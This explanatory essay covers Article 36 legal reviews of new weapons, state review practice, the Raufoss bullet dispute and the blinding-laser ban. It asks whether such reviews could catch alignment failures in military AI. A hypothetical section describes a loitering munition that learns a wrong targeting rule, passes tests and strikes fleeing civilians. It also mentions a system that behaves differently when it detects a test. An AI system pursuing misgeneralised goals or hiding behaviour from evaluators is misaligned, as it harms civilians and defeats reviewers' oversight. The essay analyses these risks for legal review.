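# Legal reviews of new weapons, from blinding lasers to autonomous weapons, and whether they could detect alignment failures in military AI

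## What a weapons review is, and what an alignment failure in a weapon would be

A weapons review is the legal check a state makes on a new weapon before its armed forces use it. Reviewers ask whether the forces could use it lawfully and, if so, under what conditions. The duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. The duty is part of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, but unlike most of that law it also applies in peacetime. States also control weapons by treaty, sometimes before a weapon spreads and sometimes only after it has killed and injured civilians for years.

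These arrangements developed around bullets, gas, mines and bombs. Armed forces are now putting artificial intelligence into weapons and into the software that proposes targets, which introduces a kind of fault that older weapons did not have. An AI system can run exactly as built and still pursue something other than what its designers or users intended. Researchers call this an alignment failure. Whether a weapons review could catch one depends on what the law requires reviewers to look for and what evidence they receive.

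### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 is a single sentence. It obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to work out whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The drafters left the key terms undefined. Buchan (2026) examines each of them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, often relying on *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes and helps to develop the laws of war.

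The duty to review begins when a state studies a new weapon. On Buchan's account, this includes a ministry paying a university to research one, although a review at that stage can be brief. Development requires a closer review. Acquisition includes buying from a company or another government, and the buyer has to do its own review because sellers may make claims about accuracy or even legality that prove wrong in practice. Adoption means entry into service.

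A weapon is, roughly, something a force can attack with. "Means of warfare" is a broader term that also covers equipment that directly affects offensive capability without being a weapon itself. Buchan counts software that helps pick targets as such equipment, even when a human makes the final decision. "Methods" are the ways forces use weapons and equipment, such as sending drones in swarms.

A rifle that other armies have carried for thirty years still counts as "new" to a state that buys it for the first time. The ICRC also counts an existing weapon that has been modified, and one whose owner has joined a treaty that may affect the weapon's legality. How big the modification must be is hard to settle for software, which changes all the time. Buchan would require a fresh review only after a material change, such as turning a program that defends a state's own networks into one that pursues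 attackers onto theirs, but not after fitting a drone with a lighter airframe. Australia's defence department takes a broader view and intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life.

The words "in some or all circumstances" matter most in practice. A few weapons are unlawful in all circumstances, and poison is the standard example. Most are lawful in some uses and unlawful in others, so the reviewer has to write down the limits. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer could approve the vehicle and tell commanders about these limits. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, reviewers only have to consider a weapon's "normal or expected use", since soldiers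 can misuse almost any weapon.

Article 36 leaves the procedure to each state, which may use a standing committee or a single official. States tend to keep the results secret, and researchers can name only about twenty that carry out reviews. The ICRC argues that the duty to review weapons falls on every state, including those not party to the Protocol, because a state that may not use illegal weapons has to find out which ones are illegal. The United States, which never ratified the Protocol, reviews its weapons as a matter of policy but denies that customary law (the unwritten rules that states follow and accept as binding) obliges it to.

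### From St Petersburg to 1977

The ICRC's guide begins the history in 1868. In 1863, Russian military authorities had invented a bullet that exploded on hitting something hard, mainly to blow up ammunition wagons. A modified version in 1867 also exploded on soft targets, which made it a weapon against people. According to *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, on the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, the Russian government did not want to use the bullet or let another country benefit from it, so it proposed a ban.

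The result was the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, whose parties gave up explosive or inflammable projectiles under 400 grammes in wars among themselves. They reasoned that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and that disabling soldiers is enough to do this. By this reasoning, a weapon that uselessly aggravates the suffering of disabled men, or makes their death inevitable, goes beyond the aim. In the last paragraph, the parties reserved the right to reach a further understanding once someone had drawn up "a precise proposition" about future improvements in armament.

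This paragraph provides for talks between governments after somebody makes a proposal, but it does not oblige any state to examine its own weapons, so it hardly supports Buchan's view that it is an early form of the duty to review. Jevglevskaja (2017), in *Legal Review of New Weapons*, compared 13 earlier instruments on weapons with Article 36 and found that none resembled it. She suggests that its predecessor was instead a set of German military legal provisions from 1961, which required tests before the use of any new weapon to show whether it broke an express prohibition or a general principle. The records of the conference that negotiated the Protocol between 1974 and 1977 give no clear evidence of motives, but she concludes that Germany and the United Kingdom were the main states behind the article.

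The first draft of Article 36 was much narrower than the final text. In October 1973 the ICRC proposed that states studying or developing new weapons should determine whether their use would "cause unnecessary injury", and described this as something new in treaty law. That wording would not have required reviewers to ask whether a weapon endangered civilians. By 1977 the negotiators had extended the duty to states acquiring or adopting weapons, and had replaced the single test with all international law binding the state. Without that second change, Article 36 would have little to do with whether AI weapons attack the right targets, the question that now dominates debate about them.

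### The rules a weapon has to meet

Reviewers begin with rules about the specific weapon. Treaties or customary law prohibit poison, chemical and biological weapons, expanding bullets, and weapons that injure mainly with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Other rules only restrict how a weapon is used. For instance, forces may not drop incendiary weapons from the air on a military objective in an area where civilians are concentrated. The ICRC (2017) lists this restriction alongside the outright bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A treaty ban binds only the states that have joined the treaty, so reviewers in two countries can correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same cluster munition.

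Jevglevskaja points out in *International Law and Weapons Review* that most weapons in states' arsenals have no rule of their own and fall under general, rather abstract rules, which are effective only if each state applies them to each new weapon.

The oldest of these rules protects soldiers by forbidding weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The doubled phrase reflects a difference between English and French wording. *The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering* (2021) explains that the English text of a draft code from the 1870s referred to unnecessary suffering, while the French text referred to *maux superflus* (superfluous harms), which include needless deaths as well as pain.

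Another general rule forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The Protocol describes two kinds: weapons that forces cannot direct at a specific military objective, and weapons whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. A rocket that may land anywhere within several kilometres of its aim point would be an example of the first, and a contagious disease would be an example of the second.

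Distinction, proportionality and precautions concern attacks more than objects. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Precautions require planners to do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm low, and to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. How these rules apply depends on the situation. In an example Buchan uses, a soldier who fires into dense woodland because the leaves rustled is probably attacking indiscriminately, but probably not if intelligence has warned of an ambush from that wood.

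A lawyer in a ministry cannot know such things years in advance, but can ask whether the weapon will allow a commander to comply. If its destructive radius is very wide, forces may find it hard to strike a target among civilians without breaking the rules, and the ICRC advises reviewers to attach conditions that then go into the rules of engagement. To judge whether a commander could comply, reviewers need technical data, including the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, failure rates, and whether users can confine the weapon's foreseeable effects to the target. This part of the review is larger for an AI weapon. When software selects the target, some of the judgement that the law expected of a commander is made during the software's design and training, and the reviewer may be the only lawyer who examines it at that stage.

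The last provision is the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899. Where no treaty applies, it leaves people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". The ICRC says reviewers should reject a weapon that in itself violates those principles. The US delegation told a meeting in Geneva in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon. Buchan also takes the weaker view that lawyers may use the clause to interpret other rules but not as a separate test. He accepts that the stronger reading would strongly constrain weapons that target people without human control.

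### Reviews, pre-emptive bans and bans after harm

A state's own review is the only one of these controls that can cover any weapon, however obscure. It also gets the least outside scrutiny, because the state that wants the weapon is the one that reviews it, usually using its own test data or the manufacturer's, and it rarely publishes the outcome.

A pre-emptive ban is a treaty prohibition that states agree to before armed forces have widely deployed the weapon. The usual example is the protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted on 13 October 1995, as Doswald-Beck recounts in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. It belongs to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. The ban on exploding bullets is another example, though unusually, the country that invented the bullet asked for the ban. Negotiators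 of a pre-emptive ban have few victims to point to and must argue from the weapon's likely effects.

The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, by contrast, came in 1997 and 2008, after decades of use. By then nobody had to predict the weapons' effects, because surgeons and mine-clearance teams had seen them, but armies had also built up stockpiles. Even a late ban changes later reviews, since a reviewer in a state that has joined the treaty no longer has to weigh that weapon under the general rules.

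### Alignment failure in a loitering munition

An alignment failure happens when a system competently pursues something other than what its designers or users intended. The system's competence distinguishes this fault from a breakdown.

A loitering munition is a small drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives into it. In a hypothetical case, an army buys one to attack military vehicles. The developers trained its software on thousands of labelled pictures instead of writing in a definition of "military vehicle", and training produced a rule that fitted the examples.

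It is a malfunction if the seal on the camera cracks, moisture gets in, and the munition dives at a patch of hot road. A part no longer meets its specification, and engineers have long experience of estimating how often parts fail. It is human error if the camera works but an officer miscopies a grid reference and sends the munition over a road that his own side's trucks are using. Aiming it at a hospital on purpose would be deliberate unlawful use, and the fault would lie with the officer, not the weapon.

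Now suppose that the camera works and the order is right. In the training pictures, military vehicles always drove in columns and civilian ones rarely did, so training produced a rule that amounts to "attack vehicles in a column". The test pictures came from the same places. Say they showed 500 military vehicles, all in columns, and 500 civilian vehicles, 10 of them in columns. The rule gets 990 of the 1,000 right, so the test report gives an accuracy of 99 per cent. Then civilians flee fighting in a town in 200 cars and buses. Of these, 180 are in a column, and the rule marks all 180 as targets. The munition tracks the leading bus through the dust and hits it.

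The munition searched, tracked and struck as well as ever, but it attacked the wrong thing. An investigator would find no broken part and no bad order. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system that behaved well in training keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. A difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use is called a distribution shift.

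In a system this simple, a wrong goal is hard to distinguish from a classification error, and "goal" is arguably too grand a word for a rule about columns. The distinction matters more as software takes over more of the task, because a system that plans its own search and chooses among several ways of attacking can do a lot of competent work towards the wrong goal. The convoy is also a mild case, since a system that behaved differently when it detected a test would be much harder for a reviewer to deal with.

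Buchan describes much of the same mechanism without using the term. He writes that systems trained on incomplete, synthetic or biased data may act unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings, and that developers often cannot explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Good test results may then be "more luck than judgement". If a system keeps learning after it enters service, the results of even thorough testing apply only to the version tested.

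### Why the law asks about foreseeable effects

A lawyer can apply all the rules above without deciding what a machine "wants". Article 36 is about a weapon's employment, and the general rules depend on what a weapon is of a nature to cause, what an attack may be expected to cause, and whether users can direct the weapon and limit its effects. The English wording has also moved away from purpose. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbade arms "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering", which sounds like a reference to somebody's purpose, while the Protocol of 1977 uses "of a nature to cause". Purpose still matters in a few rules, such as the ban on lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but there it is the purpose of the human designers.

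There are good reasons to judge a weapon by its effects. Only states and people have legal duties. The passengers on the bus die whether a cracked seal or a learned rule sent the munition towards them. A test based on effects also lets reviewers avoid an argument about machine minds that nobody could settle in time for a procurement decision.

The army bought the munition to search roads for military vehicles, so the allowance for misuse does not help the reviewer. The difficulty is deciding whether the strike was "foreseeable", which depends on what the reviewer asked to see. A reviewer who read only the figure of 99 per cent would have had no warning, but one who asked for the results on civilian vehicles in columns would have found that the software got all ten wrong.

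## How states have reviewed new weapons in practice

Article 36 does not specify a review procedure, so governments have developed their own. The ICRC's 2006 guide comes closest to a common template, and government experts from ten countries commented on its drafts. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes practice within individual ministries, based on questionnaire answers from nine governments.

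The guide is becoming outdated. *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), an article on The Strategist, an Australian defence think tank's website, reported that an update was already on the way. Five years later, the ICRC's *Weapons and international humanitarian law* (2024) still described the update as a project, and Buchan was still using the 2006 text in 2026.

### One review, from request to decision

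Suppose an army wants a shoulder-fired rocket that kills mainly by blast, for use against enemy troops inside buildings. The legal review starts when someone tells the reviewers about the weapon. A Swedish ordinance requires the armed forces and defence agencies to report every weapons project. In Australia, a 2005 instruction requires the head of capability development to request reviews as a major purchase moves through approval. In the Netherlands, the service that wants a new weapon notifies the reviewers by email or memo.

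All of these review systems depend on an official recognising the item as a weapon. That is easy for a rocket but harder for the equipment used with it. The Australian instruction counts "targeting devices" as weapons, while the US Army's definition of a weapon system covers only components that directly injure or damage. Software that picks targets could therefore fall under the Australian definition but not the US Army's.

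The ICRC wants reviewers to examine a new weapon at the design stage, again when there are prototypes, and in any case before anyone signs a contract. This is partly to save money, since an army that finds a legal problem late has paid for something it cannot use. As of 2017, the Pentagon's general policy did not specify a stage for the review. Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand all have a fast track for urgent requests, so there is least time for testing when troops are about to use the weapon.

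The four review systems below differ most in how independent the reviewers are of the people who want the weapon. The entries for Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States rely mainly on Boulanin and Verbruggen, and those for Australia rely mainly on the ICRC's summary of the 2005 instruction.

| | Who reviews | Where the evidence comes from | What a finding does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (since 1974) | An independent delegation of legal, medical, military and technical experts, whom the government appoints | The agency that wants the weapon; the delegation can ask for more | Advises on changes to the design or limits on use; the agency can appeal to the government |
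| United Kingdom (since 1998) | Military lawyers from the three services; another lawyer checks their work | The manufacturer and the armed forces; the ministry may run its own tests | Gives the ministry formal written legal advice |
| United States (since 1974) | An authorised lawyer, usually in the service that is buying | The service's own developers, who under Army rules must run experiments if the lawyer asks | No purchase without a legal review, but the lawyer alone cannot impose conditions |
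| Australia (2005 rules) | One official, the head of the defence force's legal service | Defence agencies for health, capability and science | No purchase without a legal review; the official keeps a register of all reviews |

Sweden's delegation is the most independent of the four, but it handles only two or three weapons a year and relies on tests that the requesting agency arranged. The delegation can send back results that fall short of scientific standards or are hard to interpret. In Britain, the experts whom the lawyers consulted must confirm that the advice states the facts correctly before anyone signs, which is a sensible precaution when lawyers are summarising engineering.

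The reviewers would begin with a technical description of the rocket, covering how the warhead works, its purpose and the kind of target it is meant to hit. Then they would look at its performance, including its accuracy, the area it covers and how often it fails to explode. The medical evidence listed in the ICRC's guide includes the expected size of wounds, the share of victims likely to die in the field and later in hospital, and whether an ordinarily equipped hospital could treat the survivors. Surgeons know a great deal about bullets, fragments and burns, so the ICRC asks for extra evidence when a weapon injures in some other way. For a blast weapon, the reviewers would ask about lung damage, which can kill a person who has no visible wound. New Zealand's reviewers would also consider whether a weapon that leaves adults unharmed could injure a foetus.

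Reviewers all rely partly on information from others. Belgium's commission always asks for the manufacturer's description, and can run tests or use another state's results. Dutch reviewers decide how far to trust a manufacturer's data based partly on past experience with the company, and never accept its assurance that a weapon is lawful. The ICRC says that a state buying a weapon cannot simply rely on another government's legal evaluation. In practice, the Dutch sometimes accept such an evaluation as an assurance if the other government will substantiate it or has a good record.

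In its answers to the SIPRI questionnaire, the Netherlands said that its legal review does not usually cover reliability, although reviewers can consider it if they have data. Boulanin and Verbruggen report the ministry's explanation that procurement officials already examine reliability closely because the safety of personnel is paramount. But a weapon can be safe for the soldiers who fire it and still leave unexploded charges among civilians. Germany, by contrast, requires a statement on reliability and on the risks that remain when forces use the weapon as intended. The ICRC's list, which dates from 2006, includes failure rates but nothing specific to software.

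The reviewers then apply the law to this evidence. No treaty bans blast weapons as such, although the limits on incendiary weapons would apply to the rocket if its makers had designed it mainly to start fires. Under the general rules, the reviewers weigh the lung injuries against the rocket's military purpose. Some states also ask whether a less harmful weapon would do the same job.

Governments disagree about what else the analysis should include. British and Norwegian reviewers try to consider law that is likely to take effect soon, so that the army does not buy something a treaty is about to ban, while Belgian reviewers apply only current law. Governments also differ on targeting, which matters more for weapons that choose targets. According to the American account, targeting questions generally do not settle whether a weapon is lawful, because they depend on the facts of each operation.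 Dutch reviewers consider targeting concerns and usually turn them into conditions.

A review can end in approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. The rocket would probably be approved with conditions, perhaps a rule against firing it into a building where troops have reason to expect civilians. Dutch reviewers have approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions, and these conditions bind all the armed forces. German officials say that law alone settles only a small number of cases, such as when a weapon is banned outright.

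The legal force of a refusal varies by country. The ICRC argues that the law requires a state to halt the purchase of a weapon if reviewers find it unlawful. In New Zealand, the legal director's decision is binding and cannot be appealed. In Belgium and Norway, the findings are advisory, though ministers and commanders usually follow them.

### How many states review, and what they publish

In 2006 the ICRC named six states that had shown it their procedures: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. France and the United Kingdom said they carried out reviews but had not released their instructions. In 2019 The Strategist put the figure at "fewer than 20" countries worldwide, with only Australia and New Zealand on record in the Asia–Pacific region. SIPRI has used the same figure for states with a formal review mechanism. There seems to be no newer count, and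 Buchan still cites the 2019 figure.

That is a poor record for a treaty with more than 170 parties. The count also includes the United States, which is not a party, so outsiders can name about one party in ten that does what Article 36 requires. The true share may be higher, because some governments may have an official who checks purchases without disclosing it. Others may buy only rifles and ammunition that dozens of armies already use, but the duty covers those purchases too. Buchan thinks many parties are probably in breach.

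No international body oversees the reviews, as SIPRI (2015) pointed out, and states do not have to share their conclusions, so outsiders cannot check them. The advocacy group Article 36 (2016) adds that there are no established international standards for conducting a review. On the ICRC's reading of the Protocol, a party can demand only a description of another party's review procedure.

States differ in how secret they keep their reviews. Swedes can request the delegation's decisions and any unclassified documents, and New Zealand's records may be available under its official information law. Belgium does not classify its reviews but restricts them to people who need to know. Accounts of American practice conflict. The ICRC's guide, relying on a 2001 presentation by a US Army lawyer, says that most American reviews are unclassified and that the public can obtain them. The Pentagon's answers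 in Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the records as classified because they contain company data and military secrets. Either the US tightened access or the two accounts describe different documents.

Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid, because a good review describes exactly where a weapon performs badly, and an enemy could exploit that. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the reviewers asked the right questions.

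### Whether custom requires a review

About twenty states are outside the Protocol, so it matters whether customary law requires them to review new weapons. The best evidence that it does is how many states have joined the treaty. International courts have sometimes accepted that very wide and representative participation in a treaty can help create a parallel customary rule. The practice is also older than Article 36, since Sweden and the United States set up formal reviews in 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol.

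Arguing from the number of parties runs into what lawyers call the Baxter paradox. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, their conduct may show only that they are following it, and few states remain outside whose conduct could show that a customary duty exists. The conduct of those few therefore carries extra weight. Buchan finds that only two of them, the United States and Israel, are known to review weapons, and neither helps the case for a customary duty. The United States denies the duty outright. Israel told a meeting in 2016 that reviews are the "best instrument" for making sure a state uses only lawful weapons, but did not call them a duty.

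Low compliance also weakens the argument, because it is hard to show a general practice of reviewing weapons when most of the states that promised to do so apparently do not.

The ICRC also reaches the same result from the Geneva Conventions, which oblige states "to respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law. This obligation is also customary, and a state can hardly ensure respect if it gives its soldiers weapons that nobody has checked. Buchan accepts that the obligation requires a check, but he thinks it need only happen before a weapon reaches the battlefield and need only cover humanitarian law. Article 36 requires review from an earlier stage and against more law. Jevglevskaja has called it "fallacious" to treat the two duties as identical.

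The narrower duty seems more convincing because it does not depend on a widespread practice that nobody can document, and a review before use would still catch an unlawful weapon. But it would not require a review early in development, when changing a design is cheap.

### Normal or expected use

Reviewers can set aside misuse, such as a soldier shooting prisoners with a rifle, because otherwise no weapon would pass. But the phrase "normal or expected use" doesn't specify who decides what is normal. Usually the service that wants the weapon decides, through a statement of purpose, a doctrine or a set of operating procedures. National wording differs too. British reviewers look at a weapon's design and intended use, and Belgian reviewers look at its "normal and foreseeable" use. New Zealand considers all likely operational environments, which is broader because a weapon may be likely to operate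 in environments nobody intended. Germany instead asks whether there are enough realistic operations in which forces could use the weapon lawfully.

These differences matter when soldiers predictably use a weapon in ways its designers did not intend. An army may buy a gun for shooting at vehicles, knowing that its soldiers will also fire it at people in a firefight. This is not misuse in the way that shooting prisoners is, and a reviewer who leaves it out has not assessed the weapon as soldiers will actually use it. The ICRC partly guards against this by asking for a new review when evidence emerges about how a weapon performs in service.

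### The dispute over the Raufoss round

A disagreement of this kind arose over a bullet from Raufoss, Norway. Heavy machine guns and large sniper rifles fire the 12.7-millimetre (.50 calibre) round, which contains an incendiary mixture, a small explosive charge and a hard tungsten core. When it hits a surface such as a helicopter's skin, the incendiary in its nose ignites and burns back through the bullet to the explosive. By then the bullet is inside the target, where it bursts into about fifteen burning fragments that can wreck an engine or a fuel system.

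The round weighs about 43 grams, roughly a ninth of the 400-gram limit in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Read literally, the Declaration covers it even if it is called an anti-materiel weapon, because the text makes no exception for bullets aimed at equipment. Armies have ignored the literal reading for a century. Small explosive and incendiary rounds were in common use in the Second World War, and Finabel (2026), an organisation of European armies, lists .50 calibre multipurpose rounds among the explosive munitions that have spread despite the old declarations. *Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) formulates the modern customary rule more narrowly, forbidding the use against people of bullets "which explode within the human body". The legal question therefore became whether the round explodes inside the body, which a laboratory could test.

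The fullest account of the tests is by W. Hays Parks, a retired US Marine colonel who wrote the American legal reviews of the round and led the American delegation in the dispute. It appeared in *Small Arms Review* in 2006. Parks has no patience with the ICRC, which he thinks has neither the mandate nor the expertise to judge weapons.

In December 1998 an ICRC representative showed American officials the results of tests that, in the ICRC's view, proved the round unlawful. The testers had fired it at full velocity from 100 metres into blocks of glycerin soap, a standard substitute for flesh. Parks raised several objections:

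- Soap does not spring back. Flesh stretches around a passing bullet and then mostly closes again, whereas soap keeps the cavity at its widest, so an ordinary bullet of the same calibre would have left a similar hole.
- The blocks were still in one piece, which he took as proof that nothing had exploded inside them.
- Each block was 50 centimetres long and the testers used three in a row. An adult man is about 30 centimetres thick, so the bullet had passed through the equivalent of five men.
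- The round's intended targets are 500 to 1,500 metres away, where the bullet arrives more slowly than it does at 100.

Experts from Norway, Belgium, Switzerland and the United States, which all manufactured the round, met the ICRC in Geneva in March 1999 and demanded new tests. They agreed that a bullet would be illegal if it was designed to explode on hitting a human body. Parks describes the ICRC as holding that a bullet was unlawful if there was any chance, in any circumstances, that it would explode in a human body. Neither standard fits well with "normal or expected use". A bullet that often exploded in people by accident could be lawful under the governments' standard, which depends on design, while a single freak result could make a bullet unlawful under the ICRC's.

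The second series took place at a Swiss range in Thun that September, with the ICRC observing. The testers again fired from 100 metres, but mostly with less propellant, so that the bullet hit at the speed it would have at 500 metres. They fired into soap and also ballistic gelatin, which behaves more like muscle. According to Parks, no bullet exploded in either material at the reduced speed, and none did in gelatin at full speed.

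The official Swiss report was less clear-cut. It raised the possibility that the charge had deflagrated (burned very fast without detonating) late in six of eighteen shots, and early in two shots at full velocity. Parks insists on the difference between deflagration and detonation, but it would matter little to a wounded soldier, since this bullet is meant to burst into fragments by deflagrating. Nor would the difference make the round lawful under the 1868 text, which also forbids small projectiles charged with "inflammable substances". The late cases matter less because they came after the bullet had gone through soap equivalent to three men, so it would already have left the first person it hit.

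Two years later the ICRC raised the matter with the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, in a paper called *Ensuring respect for the 1868 St. Petersburg Declaration* (2001). Parks complains that the ICRC claimed half the shots in the two series had exploded, which he calls wholly at odds with the results. Part of the gap may depend on whether deflagrations count as explosions. The Swiss report had possible deflagrations in eight of the eighteen shots, or 44 per cent, if the two early cases were among those eighteen. The United States resisted new regulation, and Norway told the conference in December 2001 that the round fully complied with international law, with no government disagreeing.

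Some members of the Norwegian parliament were not quite satisfied, and their questions led the defence ministry to commission an analysis. In 2004 the research director of Norway's defence research institute concluded that the Swiss had misread the marks in the soap. He thought gases from the small incendiary charge in the nose had flowed back into the blocks and made the marks, and that the main explosive would have gone off only outside the blocks. This may well be right, but the finding comes from the government of the country that invented the round.

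The evidence in Parks's account favours the governments at long range, but their case is weaker at short range. The American experts said that tests at 100 metres were invalid because the round is primarily for use against distant equipment. Yet Parks also writes that neither law nor doctrine prohibits American forces from deliberately shooting at people with it, and that the Navy and Marine Corps issue the more accurate grade to snipers. If doctrine allows those shots, a review should treat them as part of the expected use, including the chance that some will be at short range. A reviewer could have approved the round for use against materiel only, but Parks mentions no such condition. He also does not describe any shots at targets with bone or body armour, although two millimetres of metal are enough to set the bullet off at long range.

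In 1997 the manufacturer replaced the ammunition's main explosive with a less sensitive one, but both test series used bullets made in 1989 and 1994. Parks treats this as another flaw in the tests, and he is right as far as evidence about newly made bullets is concerned. It also means that the older, more sensitive version had been in service for years. The US Navy's safety board approved the round in March 1985, but Parks dates his legal reviews to 1998 and 2000 and mentions no earlier one.

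By 2006 more than two dozen countries had Nammo's 12.7mm multipurpose round. The company's product page, *12.7mm x 99 MultiPurpose (.50 cal)*, now advertises an improved version that produces more fragments.

### Weapons that a review changed or stopped

The Raufoss dispute did not change the weapon. The explosive had been changed before the ICRC approached the Americans, and Parks, in his account, does not connect that change with a legal review.

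Clear cases of a review making a difference are scarce. Neither the ICRC's guide nor the entries on Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom in Boulanin and Verbruggen name a weapon that a review stopped. The best example of a review changing how weapons are used is Belgian, and it concerns a class of weapons rather than a single product. Engineers at the Royal Military Academy fired supposedly non-lethal projectiles at substitutes for the human body and modelled the impacts on computers. The Belgian commission used their results to recommend guidelines for users, including safe distances. Many Dutch approvals have come with conditions, though the number is unspecified. The Dutch reviewers also extensively rewrote one of their opinions in 2015, but the compendium does not specify which weapon it concerned or why they changed their minds.

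A lack of recorded refusals does not mean that reviewers approve everything. Dutch officials tell the requesting service early if an opinion is going to be negative, so that it can withdraw the request or propose something else. A weapon withdrawn this way is never recorded as a refusal, and a designer who drops an idea after talking to a lawyer may leave no record at all. But refusals would also be missing if reviewers hardly ever objected, and the published record is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Sweden is probably the best place to look for an answer, because its delegation reports to the government every year and anyone can ask to see its unclassified decisions.

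## Blinding lasers: a weapon banned before it was widely used

Governments publish few weapons reviews, so outsiders can rarely compare a reviewer's reasoning with what states later decided about the same weapon. Blinding lasers are an exception. In September 1988 the US Army's lawyers concluded that soldiers could lawfully use a laser to blind an enemy, and most of their argument is public. In October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, and by then the United States supported the ban.

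### The first proposals

Armed forces use lasers mainly to measure distances and to mark targets for guided weapons. The beams are dangerous to sight because the eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto a tiny spot on the retina, making the light about 100,000 times more intense. A strong pulse burns the retina and can cause bleeding inside the eye. The campaign group Human Rights Watch reported in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) that doctors have no treatment for the damage. A weaker pulse only dazzles. Distance, dust and fog weaken a beam, so the same laser can dazzle one soldier and permanently blind another who is closer.

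According to Human Rights Watch, interest in small lasers as weapons in their own right began in the early 1970s. US Army studies in the early 1980s predicted that they would be "highly effective force multipliers". In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare their use against people illegal. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who worked on the issue for years, recalls that a few interested states objected and most others thought such weapons were science fiction. Sweden tried again at the United Nations in 1986, 1987 and 1988. By 1988 it had accepted that forces could lawfully dazzle soldiers, or blind them by accident while using a laser to measure distance, but it still found little support.

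### The 1988 memorandum

The American opinion followed a few months later. W. Hays Parks, who went on to write the US reviews of the Raufoss round, prepared it for the Army's most senior lawyer, and lawyers from the Navy and Air Force agreed with it. The ICRC reprints it in its casebook as *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988). The opinion answered a general question about lasers rather than reviewing a particular weapon, and lawyers reviewing individual lasers could then rely on the answer.

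No treaty mentioned lasers, so Parks applied the general rule against unnecessary suffering. He argued that a reviewer should compare a weapon with the other weapons that wound soldiers on a modern battlefield. Fragments, bullets and mines had blinded American soldiers in both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. He considered the laser more humane because those weapons also often kill and a blinding laser does not. Some critics objected that blindness outlasts the war. Parks replied that the law has never required that a weapon's wounds heal, and that US government disability tables rated blindness as equal to other permanent disabilities.

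Parks also thought a ban would make the law inconsistent. A gunner could lawfully blind soldiers riding on a tank while pointing a rangefinder at it, but could not deliberately blind a soldier walking ten metres away with a laser. He claimed that the law of war contained no comparable case. He also took the failure of the Swedish proposals as an acknowledgement that blinding was legal, reasoning that nobody would need a new rule if it were already illegal.

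This last argument is the weakest, because states also write treaties to settle disputes about what the law already forbids. Sweden had told a UN committee in 1987 that existing principles arguably prohibited blinding and that a treaty should spell them out.

The argument about the tank also fails, because the law has a comparable case. *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons* (Carnahan, 1996) explains that small explosive bullets are generally lawful against aircraft, even though they aggravate the crew's wounds, while the old ban still applies to their use against soldiers in land warfare. Carnahan does not oppose lasers, and was apparently the officer who approved Parks's memorandum for the Air Force.

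Parks's comparison with other wounds is more persuasive, but he compared one injury with another and gave no figures for how often each weapon causes lasting harm. According to studies cited by Human Rights Watch, conventional weapons permanently incapacitate about one casualty in ten, and 60 per cent of casualties recover completely. A laser built to blind might permanently disable a far larger share of the people it injured. It might not spare their lives either, because troops would probably then shoot a soldier who could no longer see to take cover.

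The ICRC's campaign also used weak numbers. It suggested that serious eye damage might account for 25 to 50 per cent of all casualties if blinding became common practice. Carnahan pointed out that bullets had caused only 23 per cent of the wounds among 12,958 Afghan casualties treated by the ICRC. Mines and fragments caused most of the rest, so it seems unlikely that a new aimed weapon could blind so many.

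The rule on unnecessary suffering weighs suffering against military advantage, yet Parks's memorandum contains almost nothing about what an army gains by blinding people, apart from a remark that a more powerful laser also works against sensors at longer range. Carnahan went through the possible uses, and lasers against aircraft looked valuable to him. In one US simulation, the defenders "destroyed" every attacking aircraft on the first run and two out of ten after the pilots had changed tactics. He also defended lasers that attack the optics of tanks and snipers. But he called the value of a rifle that blinds the naked eye "marginal at best", and thought there was a good argument that it would break the rule even without a treaty. Because he considered military value, he came close to the opposite of Parks's answer for this one weapon, though both applied the same rule.

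### How the United States changed its position

The ICRC held four expert meetings between June 1989 and April 1991. Participants at the first discussed whether anyone was likely to build such weapons in quantity, and those at the second studied what lasers do to the eye. At the third, doctors and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries, largely because governments opposed to a ban kept arguing that it is better to be blind than dead. The last brought together 37 officials from 22 countries and six of the scientists. They disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding people with lasers, but a large majority wanted a treaty.

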